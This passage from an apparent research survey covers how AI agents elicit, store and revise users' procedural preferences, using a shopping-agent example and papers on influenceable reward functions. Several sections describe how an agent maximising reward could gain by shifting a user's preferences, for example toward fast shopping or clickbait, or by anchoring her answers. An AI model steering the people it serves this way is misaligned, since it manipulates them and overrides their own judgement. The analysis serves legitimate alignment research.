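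Newer work has relaxed parts of this assumption, but not all of it at once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preference to change from one round to the next, but she always knows what it is, and the assistant sees the resulting reward. In the assistive bandit, the person has to learn her preference and the robot sees only her requests, but her preference doesn't change.

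In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) come closest to studying how people construct preferences. They argue that a question is enough to elicit some preferences, while others require examples and others an explanation, as when a shopper can't choose between two fabrics she has never heard of. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. However, any written answer counted as a preference, and the researchers didn't ask again later, so some of these preferences may have lasted no longer than the task.

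Saracay and colleagues tested five language models with simulated shoppers, and the models struggled. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences, but when it had to help the shopper form them in conversation, the two chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models volunteered explanations. However, each simulated shopper had a target item from the beginning, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, and "constructing" a preference meant becoming aware of one of that item's features. Once formed, a preference never changed, though Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may revise theirs. A model that talked a shopper into liking a different item would have been scored as failing, even though a real shopper might have been happy with it.

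## How agents can record and revise preferences about procedure

When a shopper who has never used an agent tells one to ask before every purchase, the agent has to store the instruction, decide what it covers, follow it, and later find out whether she still wants it. This process of turning a person's expressed wishes into instructions an agent acts on, and later revising them, is a specification pipeline. Recent systems handle most of the steps, but they usually assume that the user already has a preference for the agent to find. This shopper may not have one yet, so every step can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss under that assumption.

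### Asking before the first run

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 attributes an agent could ask about, with 31 settings between them. They include how often the agent confirms, how much it reveals about its tools and sources, and how much initiative it takes. PrefIx is a test environment in which asking for confirmation or explaining a step counts as a tool call, like searching a website or placing an order, so software can compare the agent's log with the behaviour the user chose.

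The simulated users in PrefIx hint at their preferences in conversation but never state them. When four language models were given a sample of a user's earlier conversation, their average score for matching the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. The gains ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash, and in most models they were largest for preferences about transparency. The same four models did the scoring, though five volunteers who rated 20 conversations broadly agreed with them (a correlation of 0.75). So an agent can often infer a preference about confirmation from someone's reactions, provided that the person has one and keeps it, as every simulated user did.

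Direct questions depend on the same condition. In a proof by Liang and colleagues, each well-chosen yes-or-no question at least halves the remaining chance of error, so three questions cut it to an eighth or less. A shopper who has never used an agent can still answer three questions about confirmation, and the agent will become as certain as it would with an experienced user.

That certainty can do harm when preferences change. Liang and colleagues tested several agents on simulated users who wanted drinks and other household objects. One agent, which could ask questions before acting but could not learn from corrections, chose correctly 54.1% of the time. The researchers then gave every user new preferences, let the agents practise again and retested them. The ask-only agent fell to 35.7%, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory, because it was confident in its notes and saw nothing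 to ask about. An agent that also learned from corrections scored 70.5% before the change and 68.8% after it. In a second test, on choosing products, the ask-only agent improved after the change, from 34.4% to 56.0%, though the agent that accepted corrections still did better, at 70.3%.

### Rehearsals and demonstrations

An agent can show a user what it would do instead of asking her what she wants. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that invites speakers to a seminar, tracks their replies and fills the available dates. Before the system emails anyone, the organiser can rehearse with simulated speakers. In the rehearsal, a day of correspondence takes a minute or two. The system proposes a plan, shows which written policy the plan follows and drafts the emails, and the organiser approves or edits them. The system turns these edits into policies (such as when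 to send a reminder), email templates, and stop hooks, which are conditions under which it has to pause and ask.

Ten people used the system for an hour on each of two days. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7, and with letting it draft and send them from about 3 to 4.3. But their comfort with letting it send emails that ask a speaker to clarify something did not rise significantly. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the policies. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the policies caused the rise, but people may well hand over tasks they have seen the system do predictably.

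Rehearsal also brings up rare events early. Simulated speakers asked for funding or a new date, which forced one participant to think about how to respond. But a preference formed in rehearsal may depend on the script. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the speakers' personas for the laboratory study, so the resulting policies may partly reflect the researchers' own assumptions. The system's preset policies, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails, could also anchor users' preferences. Two organisers later used the system for three real events, over 4 to 12 days each. Their rehearsed policies worked in predictable situations but needed further changes, and one organiser adjusted how often the system followed up and how formal it was.

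Users can also show an agent how they want a task done. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a person's actions in a web browser into a workflow, a diagram of subtasks that an agent can run again. The person can edit the diagram, or adapt it to a similar task by describing what is different. Twelve people each did three tasks, using a different method for each. They got a satisfactory result on the first attempt in 9 of 12 cases by demonstrating the task, 7 of 12 by writing a prompt and 10 of 12 by building the workflow by hand. The paper concludes that demonstration captured people's intentions better than both alternatives, but the significant differences it reports are all between demonstration and prompting.

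Some participants began without a full plan, and one had only "a rough, general sense" of what to do. Demonstrating the task probably helped them form a preference, but the recording then includes the steps they took while still working out what they wanted. It also reflects the limits of doing a task by hand. In one of the paper's examples, a user looks up a phone's specifications and then its reviews, and ALLOY puts these steps in sequence, although she wants the agent to do both at once. Like the drivers who wanted a gentler ride than their own, she wants the task done differently from how she does it herself.

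### What people notice afterwards

An agent can learn from corrections only if its user notices something to correct. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Trace2Flow, which turns a finished agent run into a diagram of its steps. Twenty people reviewed runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions (65%) when they had the diagram and in 7 of 23 (30%) when they had only the chat and the output. Those who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in a spreadsheet and "assumed it worked".

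The diagram helped most when the mistake was visible in the diagram's structure. In one task, the prompt swapped two groups of articles, so each went to the wrong place. Five of six people noticed this with the diagram, compared with one of six without it.

However, every run contained a mistake, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The diagram may have made people more suspicious as well as better at spotting mistakes. Each mistake also broke a requirement that the researchers had written. A shopper with no settled preference has no such requirement to check a run against, although a diagram might still show her a step she had never considered, such as opening a store account.

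Participants then did a related task, either by editing the diagram or by writing a new prompt with the old one available. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with the prompt, but the difference was not significant. Nine preferred reusing the workflow, six preferred prompting, and five said it depended. The study didn't measure one risk of reusing a workflow, which is that any step the user missed the first time carries over as if she had chosen it.

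### "This time" and "from now on"

In the third week, the shopper's agent asks about a $4 bottle of dish soap, and she types "just buy it". She might mean this bottle, soap in general, anything cheap, or anything at all while she is in a meeting. The agent has to decide whether this is a one-off correction, which applies only to the current task, or a standing rule for future tasks.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, describe a system that makes this decision for coding agents:

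1. It checks each message for a possible correction.
2. It reads the recent conversation to work out what the correction refers to, and has to support any proposed rule with the user's exact words.
3. It decides whether the rule should last and where it applies, along with any conditions and exceptions. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers alone, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. If the meaning or scope stays unclear, it creates no active rule.
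4. It compares the correction with the existing rules and then reuses, revises, replaces or adds one. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.

The researchers tested how the system decides what to store, using 24 requests, each phrased in eight ways, for a total of 192 instructions. The system stored none of the 48 instructions that were only for the current task, held back all 24 that left it unclear when they should apply, and stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones. These results are good, but the researchers wrote each instruction to have one correct reading. An instruction like "Just buy it" has several possible readings, and the shopper may not yet know which one she means.

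TellOnce's caution suggests that the agent should treat her reply as permission to buy only this bottle. The agent could also wait until she has approved several similar purchases and then ask her what they have in common, since by then she would have some experience to draw on. This second step is an inference that nobody has tested.

DoubleAgents is quicker to generalise. In the paper's example, the system asks an organiser whether one professor may speak by video, and he types "Zoom is allowed." The system then stores a policy that lets other speakers do the same, though he may have meant to make an exception only for her. A policy that is too narrow makes an agent repeat a question, but one that is too broad leads to actions the user never considered, which is usually worse if the agent spends money.

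A one-off correction can also become a standing rule without anyone deciding that it should. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper with no experiment, gives the example of a traveller whose company payment account isn't working. She tells her agent to use her personal card "this time". On later trips the agent proposes the card again and she accepts because it is convenient, so she routinely pays her employer's bills and claims the money back. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask her about switching back once the company account works. They also want agents to say when they have not saved a preference.

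### What to write down

Long and Chilton propose that people should be able to edit the preferences, policies, permissions and histories that an agent keeps about them. The distinction between preferences and permissions is useful for the shopper, who could prefer not to be asked questions and still not give the agent permission to spend money without asking.

Two recent test designs suggest that agents could also record a label for each preference and its earlier versions. In a study for *CAPTURE* (2026), 40 people attended four to six sessions over two to three weeks. At the end of each session, they reviewed the preferences the software had extracted and labelled each one genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. A "not sure yet" label would also help, since people can't always tell at the time whether a preference will last. *EvoArena* (2026) includes simulated users whose preferences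 change up to five times, and it records every version in order.

Suppose the shopper has approved many cheap purchases, and the agent asks whether she still wants to see them all. She says, "Stop asking about small stuff," and types $10 into an empty box. A useful record might look like this:

| Entry | The shopper's record | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Her words | "Stop asking about small stuff" | Zhou and colleagues |
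| The agent's reading | Buy without asking if the price is under $10 | Inference |
| Scope and exceptions | Groceries from her usual stores | Zhou and colleagues |
| Status | Genuine, temporary, context-specific or not sure yet | *CAPTURE*, except for the last label |
| Circumstances | At work, after the fourth question that morning | Inference |
| What she had seen | 60 purchases with a question, none without | Inference |
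| How the agent asked | Empty box, no suggested amount | Inference |
| Earlier versions | "Ask me before every purchase", from before the first run | *EvoArena*; Long and Chilton |
| When to ask again | After ten purchases without a question, or if she returns one | Long and Chilton for asking again; the timing is an inference |

If an agent records a person's words separately from its interpretation of them, it can correct a misunderstanding without recording a change of mind. If she later complains that she never meant batteries, the agent misinterpreted her, and her preference may be the same as before. The agent can use its record of what she had seen to judge how much weight to give her statement, since a request for the only procedure she knows reveals little about which procedure she would prefer.

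The user should be able to open and change the record at any time. But when the agent raises the subject, it should ask what she wants now before showing her the stored $10 figure, which could anchor her answer.

### Following a stored rule

An agent may not follow a preference even when it has a good record of it. Zhou and colleagues took 29 checks from one person's corrections to coding agents over about two months, and tested six models on similar tasks. The models met 31.6% of the requirements when they had no record of them and 55.0% when the prompt included all the rules as text. They met 70.1% when each rule had explicit criteria and software checked the work against those criteria. Models sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it.

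The main tests of TellOnce used simulated users and two sets of tasks. On one set, ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna (an OpenAI model) broke at least one of the user's preferences on 99.8% of questions without memory. The best rival system reduced this to 73.6%, and TellOnce reduced it to 34.7%. Pasting TellOnce's stored rules into the prompt gave 54.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from well-written rules and the rest from selecting and enforcing them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the rules alone accounted for less than half of the improvement. The results may favor TellOnce because a single model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated users' corrections, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers. The scorer didn't know which system had produced an answer, but TellOnce had already revised its work to satisfy the same model.

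Strictly enforcing a rule helps only if the rule is right. An agent that always follows a shopper's rule about "every purchase" never shows the shopper what happens without it, whereas an agent that sometimes forgets the rule might do so by accident.

Agents also apply stored preferences where they aren't relevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories suggesting, for example, that the user was impatient or careful with money. Across 105 scenarios where these traits were irrelevant, the models still changed their tool settings. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. For example, an agent that remembers that a shopper saves money on soap could choose the slowest delivery for her medicine.

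*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with preferences about procedure. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users with separate preferences for work and personal life. During a personal session, one user asks the agent to handle one thing at a time. An agent that keeps its notes in a file records this as a general rule and follows it at work too. When a preference differed between the two contexts, agents with this kind of memory got both versions right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory.

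### When to ask again

An agent that waits for a correction will usually make at least one mistake first, which is fine for a wrong drink but not for a purchase that the shopper can't return. Asking more often prevents some mistakes but takes up her time. Suppose she needs 10 seconds to answer a question and 15 minutes to return a bad purchase. If she catches every bad purchase when asked, asking before each purchase saves time overall when more than 1 in 90 would be bad. If approval fatigue makes her catch only one bad purchase in six, asking saves time only when more than 1 in 15 would be bad.

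It makes sense for an agent to ask only when the answer may have changed. Long and Chilton suggest asking when circumstances change, and DoubleAgents pauses when a message falls outside its policies. Its detector classified 93 of 100 test messages correctly when given examples and the policies, and 79 when given neither. Three further triggers are inferences: the shopper has overruled the agent twice in the same way, she has just seen an alternative procedure for the first time, or she has begun approving questions too fast to have read them. A fixed date for asking is also worth setting, in case none of these happens.

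Showing examples first would make the question easier to answer but could bias her answer toward them. A reasonable but untested order is to ask the question with a blank answer box, offer a one-week trial of the other procedure limited to items she can return, and then ask again in the same way. If she typed $10 before the trial and $30 after it, the agent should keep both figures and note what she had seen before giving each one.

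### Simulated users who know their own minds

TellOnce's main tests used three simulated users, each with fixed preferences. The system learned from their corrections on one set of tasks, and the researchers then froze its rules and tested it on new tasks. These tests can't show whether it would cope with a user who changes her mind. Zhou and colleagues tested rule updates separately, on 16 corrections from real logs. The system made the right kind of update in 15 cases, and in 13 of those it also picked the right rule to change. They acknowledge that they haven't tested it over long periods with changing preferences.

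The paper also compared its simulation method with five real researchers at 790 points in their work. The method predicted well whether a researcher would correct the agent, but when a researcher did, it identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time.

The other systems have related gaps:

| System | Whose preferences | Whether the tests cover a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
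| PrefIx | Simulated users, one setting each | No |
| Liang and colleagues' agents | Simulated users | Yes, one switch to a new set of preferences |
| DoubleAgents | 10 people over two days, then two organisers | Only through comfort ratings and reported edits |
| ALLOY | 12 people in one session | People could edit their workflows, but nobody tracked their preferences |
| Trace2Flow | 20 people, with requirements set by the researchers | No |

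Several recent benchmarks address how agents handle changes in what a user prefers or believes. *BeliefShift* (2026) criticises earlier memory tests for treating whatever a user once said as permanently true. In *HorizonBench* (2026), preferences change after life events, and the old preference is one of the possible answers, so evaluators can distinguish an agent that relied on an outdated preference from one that simply forgot. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user whose food preferences changed over 20 tasks. An agent that kept a running summary and crossed out outdated entries served her better than one that searched old records. These benchmarks mostly cover what people like or believe, rather than how they want a task done.

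MemPABench comes closest to the shopper's situation. Each simulated user has 99 sessions with the agent, and five times the consequence of an agent's action leads the user to change one preference about procedure. For instance, a user might start requiring confirmation after the agent sends a message too early. The agent passes only if it chooses the right setting both before and after the change. Agents that kept notes in a file passed 25.4% of the time, and those with no memory passed 11.2%. When the researchers told the agents the current preference, the agents passed 98.3% of the time.

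The improvement from 11.2% to 25.4% leaves the file-based agents only slightly better than guessing. An agent that guessed at random would be right about 45% of the time on a single test in this benchmark, so it would pass roughly 20% of these double tests. The starting figure is low because an agent with no memory tends to give the same answer both times, which can't be right twice if the preference has changed.

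MemPABench also assumes that the user has a definite preference before the event and another after it. The researchers wrote the events in advance and replayed them to every agent, so an agent can't cause a change by behaving differently. Other benchmarks vary the timing more. *CAPTURE*, for example, includes gradual changes and users who switch back and forth between two preferences. But its simulated users still have definite preferences, so the tests don't cover a shopper who has no opinion about confirmation until her agent's behavior gives her one.

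The proposed four-week shopping experiment could fill this gap if the agents also kept an editable record. The researchers could then see which recorded versions, if any, matched each person's answer eight weeks later.

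## Which version of a changed preference an agent should follow

By the end of a trial week, a shopper might have given her agent three instructions about the same purchases: ask before buying anything, ask only if the price is above $10, and ask only if it is above $30. If she gave one of them by mistake, the agent can discard it. But if she meant all three, the agent can't determine which to follow even from a perfect record of what she said.

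When a person's preference changes, an agent could follow her first statement, her latest, or the one she would make if she knew more. It could use only procedures she would accept both before and after the change. Or it could follow a standard other than her preferences, such as what a good human assistant would do.

### The earlier self and the later self

The best reason to follow the shopper's first preference is that she stated it before using the agent, so the agent can't have influenced it. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that people are fairly good at defining rational principles but bad at acting on them, so developers should prefer explicit principles to observed behaviour. However, "ask me before every purchase" is hardly a principle of that kind. The shopper said it before she had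 used an agent, and the factory experiment showed how poorly people's first rules can match their priorities.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) raised a more general objection to holding people to what they once said. He argued that being the same person over time is a matter of psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees, and that past commitments bind less as that continuity weakens. This might matter for a promise that someone made at 20 and is asked to keep at 60, but it matters much less for a shopper who gave instructions five weeks ago.

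An agent has reason to follow a user's latest stated preference, because the user now has to live with the procedure and has usually seen more of it. But the agent may have caused the change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), for example, a month of personal conversations with an AI raised the share of people who preferred AI for discussing personal issues from 31.6% to 43.2%.

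Asking the shopper whether she approves of the change doesn't settle which preference the agent should follow. Legal scholars and philosophers face the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates nudges that help people satisfy clear existing preferences, or overcome a self-control problem, from those that create the preferences by which people later judge them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has looked for an alternative to the test of later approval, because people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that the test gives no single answer for some life-changing decisions, since people might be happy either way. The same thing can happen on a small scale with confirmation prompts if people learn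 to like whichever kind of agent they watch, bold or cautious.

### Five shopping trips and two sets of scores

Suppose an agent makes five shopping trips for a shopper. It can work carefully, comparing stores and checking each purchase with her, or it can work fast and buy the first suitable item. At first, she scores careful work at 10 per trip and fast work at 4. After one fast trip, her preferences change permanently, and she scores fast work at 12 and careful work at 3.

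If the agent adds up her scores as she feels them at the time, five careful trips are worth 5 × 10 = 50. Five fast trips are worth 4 + 4 × 12 = 52, because her preference changes after the first trip and she scores the other four higher. The agent therefore gets a higher total by working fast, although she disliked fast work when it started. If the agent applies her original preference to all five trips, careful work scores 50 and fast work scores 20.

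The numbers don't show which answer is right. She may have discovered that checking purchases was a waste of her evenings, or the agent may have got her used to sloppy shopping. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, likewise note that, in their own examples, a different story can make the same influence seem welcome or objectionable without changing the mathematics.

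Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions in AI. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world:

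T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the person from state θ to θ′. In the example, a fast trip moves the shopper from one θ to another.

If some way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the choice is easy. If there is no such way, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose evaluations count. They measure influence by comparison with how the person's preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every best way of pursuing it makes her preferences develop differently from that.

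The incentive can depend on how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent adds up scores as she feels them, careful work totals 30 over three trips and fast work totals 28. Over four trips both total 40, and from the fifth trip on, fast work has the higher total by a growing margin. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that adds up scores this way will cause a permanent change if the change leads to a higher average score than the person could have without it and the agent plans far enough ahead.

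Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably fix the problem. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a recommender the highest score on the next click but makes the user stop trusting its recommendations. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait.

### Eight ways to decide whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the five trips, assuming that the shopper's preferences would have stayed the same without the agent.

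| Objective | Whose scores count | Result for the five trips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | On each trip, the self who experiences it | Fast, 52 to 50 | Can make it worthwhile to change her |
| Final reward | The self at the end, for all trips | Fast, 60 to 50 | Favours any change that makes her easier to please |
| Initial reward | The first self, for all trips | Careful, 50 to 20 | Can lock in early mistakes, and may still lead to influence |
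| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the agent | Careful, 50 to 20 | Ignores improvements that only the agent could bring about, and may still lead to influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As in real-time reward, but her preferences must develop as they would without the agent | Careful | Rules out helpful influence and may leave the agent little to do |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next trip only | Careful, 10 to 4 each time | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and handles long tasks worse |
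| Privileged reward | One reward function that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Depends on what inaction means | May allow only inaction |

An agent can change someone by following their original wishes. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. An agent that follows his original wish will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however much he objects.

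Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, comes closest to doing only what both selves accept. It first rules out any option that a possible self would consider worse than the agent doing nothing. Among the remaining options, it then rules out any option if another would be better for one self and no worse for the others.

For the shopper, the result depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. Suppose that means nobody shops, which both selves score at 0. The first self scores five careful trips at 50 and five fast trips at 20, while the later self scores them at 15 and 60. Both options pass, so the rule can't choose between them. If inaction instead means that careful shopping continues, even one fast trip lowers the first self's total, so the agent has to stay careful forever. That protects a shopper whom speed would have made complacent, but it also prevents one who would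 have been glad to stop checking soap prices from discovering that.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. The privileged reward is a partial exception, because it works well if someone picks a good reward function, but picking one is the original problem. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every reward function and how each action will change the person. This strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect information.

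Adding up scores from different selves also requires that they use the same scale. The later self's 12 may not be better than the first self's 10, because she may simply give higher marks. If her 12 is worth 10 on the old scale, the fast trips total 4 + 4 × 10 = 44 and careful work scores higher. ParetoUD avoids this problem because it compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores.

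In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argues that someone who expects her values to change should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values, and must then decide how much weight to give each. If both of the shopper's selves judge all five trips, fast work is the better choice once the later self has more than 40% of the weight. Nothing in the example determines that weight, and if the agent always works carefully, the later self will never exist.

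### What she would want if she knew more

An agent could instead try to satisfy the preferences a person would have with better information. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a partial solution. It works if the person's tastes are fixed and she is still learning what they are, as the assistive bandit assumes. In practice, if the shopper doesn't know how often the agent makes bad purchases, the agent can tell her and ask again.

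More information can't settle the five-trip example, however, if fast work changed the shopper's taste rather than teaching her about it. The later score isn't a better account of what her first self wanted just because her later self has tried fast work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when preferences change through drift, deliberate choice or adapting to one's surroundings, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

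It is also risky to let an agent decide what a person would want if she were informed, because a company that earns money on every purchase has a reason to conclude that informed customers would want fewer questions. The philosopher Queloz raises a similar worry, that whoever holds power over an AI adviser could use it to manipulate its users. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design should rule out outside interference if it is followed. That is a demanding condition, so it seems safer to inform the shopper and ask her than to predict her answer.

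### The standard of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and those preferences can be incomplete, vary between contexts and change over time. They conclude that an assistant should follow norms that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. It still has to learn what each user prefers, but the norms determine how it uses that knowledge.

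They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, and admits that some choices have no clearly better option. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help the person harm them.

They accept reward functions for some narrow tasks, like buying groceries, in which people can usually trade one value against another, such as quality against cost. A shopping agent could therefore learn how much cheaper a soap has to be to justify slower delivery. But it can't learn from the shopper's scores whether it may do something that will change those scores.

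For the five trips, a good assistant would presumably start with careful work, mention the faster option and let her decide whether to try it. She might end up with the same new preference, but she would have chosen the experience that led to it. None of the eight objectives directly accounts for her consent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people's reward functions evaluate the preference changes themselves.

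The weakness of this approach is that "good assistant" is vague. Two conscientious human assistants could disagree about whether to honour a midnight request to stop asking questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive standard and that society will have to decide. They also rely on a distinction between acceptable change and manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues found hard to draw.

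Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. They would instead require every AI system to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave the rest to people's differing values. Someone would still have to set those limits. The honesty limit would forbid an agent to exaggerate the risk of scams so that the shopper kept her prompts on, even if that led to a better outcome. But it would let the agent choose its framing and emphasis, and since a single suggested number can shift what people say they want, honesty alone wouldn't prevent unwanted influence.

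*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the role-based view and accepts that an assistant's standards may sometimes override a person's preferences. This should be rare for procedural preferences. A good assistant might refuse to spend from a shared account without asking the other owner, but it shouldn't insist on comparing soap prices when nobody wants it to.

### Conditions on changing a person

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and ask which changes are acceptable. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. Their model tracks the person's preferences and beliefs as well as the state of the world. It also separates the agent's actions from the design of the interaction, including the framing of options, which designers largely control.

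Their proposed agent would try to improve the person's well-being while meeting five conditions. The last column below is an inference about how someone might check each condition for the shopper.

| Condition | What it requires | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between the layers of her preferences | Ask whether fast shopping is undermining her budget |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she doesn't wish it had gone some other readily available way | Ask her after the last trip |
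| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where they would be with a baseline system | Compare users of the two systems |
| Epistemic integrity | The beliefs behind her preferences don't become less accurate | Compare her estimate of bad purchases with the log |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the agent is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Count the settings she can still reverse |

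Kanwal and Tran leave open the research questions of how to separate the layers, measure the distances, choose the baseline and set the limits, so a developer can't yet use the conditions as a test. Epistemic integrity looks easiest to check, because a developer can look in a log to see how many purchases she returned.

Bounded influence is also measurable in principle, but its formula has problems. The formula compares average preferences under the agent with those under the baseline, and limits both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each step as a limit on speed, but it caps the size of the gap. If users' thresholds rise by $2 a week and the cap is $10, the gap exceeds the cap in the sixth week, even though the thresholds never rose quickly. The sum also keeps growing after a lasting change, even if the agent does nothing more.

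If the baseline is no agent, the condition does not distinguish discovery from manipulation. If users' thresholds rise from $15 to $30 because they find out that they dislike prompts, that uses up as much of the allowance as if the agent had talked them into it. Using a different competent agent as the baseline, as in the proposed shopping experiment, would largely avoid this problem. Kanwal and Tran allow such baselines, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor.

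Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final reward. After five fast trips, the shopper scores them at 60 and would have given careful trips 15, so she endorses what happened. Only the other conditions could reveal a problem.

Kanwal and Tran also criticise ParetoUD, arguing that inaction always satisfies it. That is true only of its first step, because the second rules out inaction whenever the agent could help one self without harming another. *Constructive Alignment* appeared at a workshop in January 2026 and doesn't yet seem to have a published reply.

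### Rules that people set against their later wishes

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that rule and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her latest statement, her rule has no effect.

Alice's rule is a precommitment, a deliberate limit on her own later choices. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the example of Odysseus, who binds himself before the Sirens' song can change what he wants. It argues that an AI system must let people revise their values, but need not honour every request to do so if the person's surroundings have predictably taken over their judgement.

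But some rules reflect uncertainty rather than precommitment. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who expect temptation gain from binding themselves, whereas people who are uncertain about the future should prefer flexibility. A shopper might say "ask me before every purchase" because she buys things at midnight and regrets them, or because she doesn't yet know whether the agent is any good. If she wants protection from herself, the agent should keep the rule even when she asks at midnight to drop it, but if she was only unsure about the agent, the rule should loosen as she gains experience with it.

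Two rules with the same wording can have different purposes, so the agent should ask about the purpose when the user sets a rule. It could ask whether the rule should still apply if she later asks to drop it, then store her answer with the rule. This suggestion is inferred from that difference in purpose, and nobody seems to have tested it with procedural preferences.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how they will treat their own rules. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) studied people who used software to limit unproductive time online and could choose how strict it was. They loosened their limits over time but expected to tighten them again soon. So when someone says she is dropping a rule "just for today", the agent should not rely on her to restore it.

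*SwitchTube* (2026) notes that a commitment tool may not work if it is too easy to override, but that people may abandon one that is too strict. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise. If the shopper asks at midnight to drop the rule, the agent could make the change at nine the next morning unless she cancels the request. A passing mood would have time to fade, and if she had thought the change through, she would only have to put up with a few more hours of prompts. In the burger example, Alice can always buy the burger herself.

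### Dropping a safeguard after smooth runs

Suppose the shopper never meant to bind herself. She has approved 60 purchases, noticed no problems, and now tells the agent to stop prompting her for approval. This is an informed revision if she understands roughly what the prompts protect her from and no longer thinks they are worth the trouble. It is complacency if she has come to underestimate the risk, or stopped thinking about it, because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

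Sixty smooth purchases are useful evidence if the user checked them. If one purchase in 20 were bad and she noticed every bad one, there would be only about a 5% chance of her seeing none in 60 (0.95⁶⁰). But if approval fatigue made her notice only one bad purchase in six, that chance would be about 61%, and the smooth record would be very weak evidence.

How much evidence she needs also depends on how serious a mistake would be. By the earlier estimate, prompts save time if more than one purchase in 90 is bad. She would need about 270 properly checked purchases without a problem to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. If all of them were groceries, they would be poor evidence about how the agent buys a laptop from an unfamiliar seller.

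A person's behaviour alone may not show whether she has become complacent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people's moral judgements over several sessions and found that some participants relied on fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have been deliberating less, in which case developers might want to ignore the change, or they may legitimately have been forming their preferences. Similarly, a shopper who once checked the price, seller and delivery date but now checks only the price may have become careless, or may have learned that the other two are always fine.

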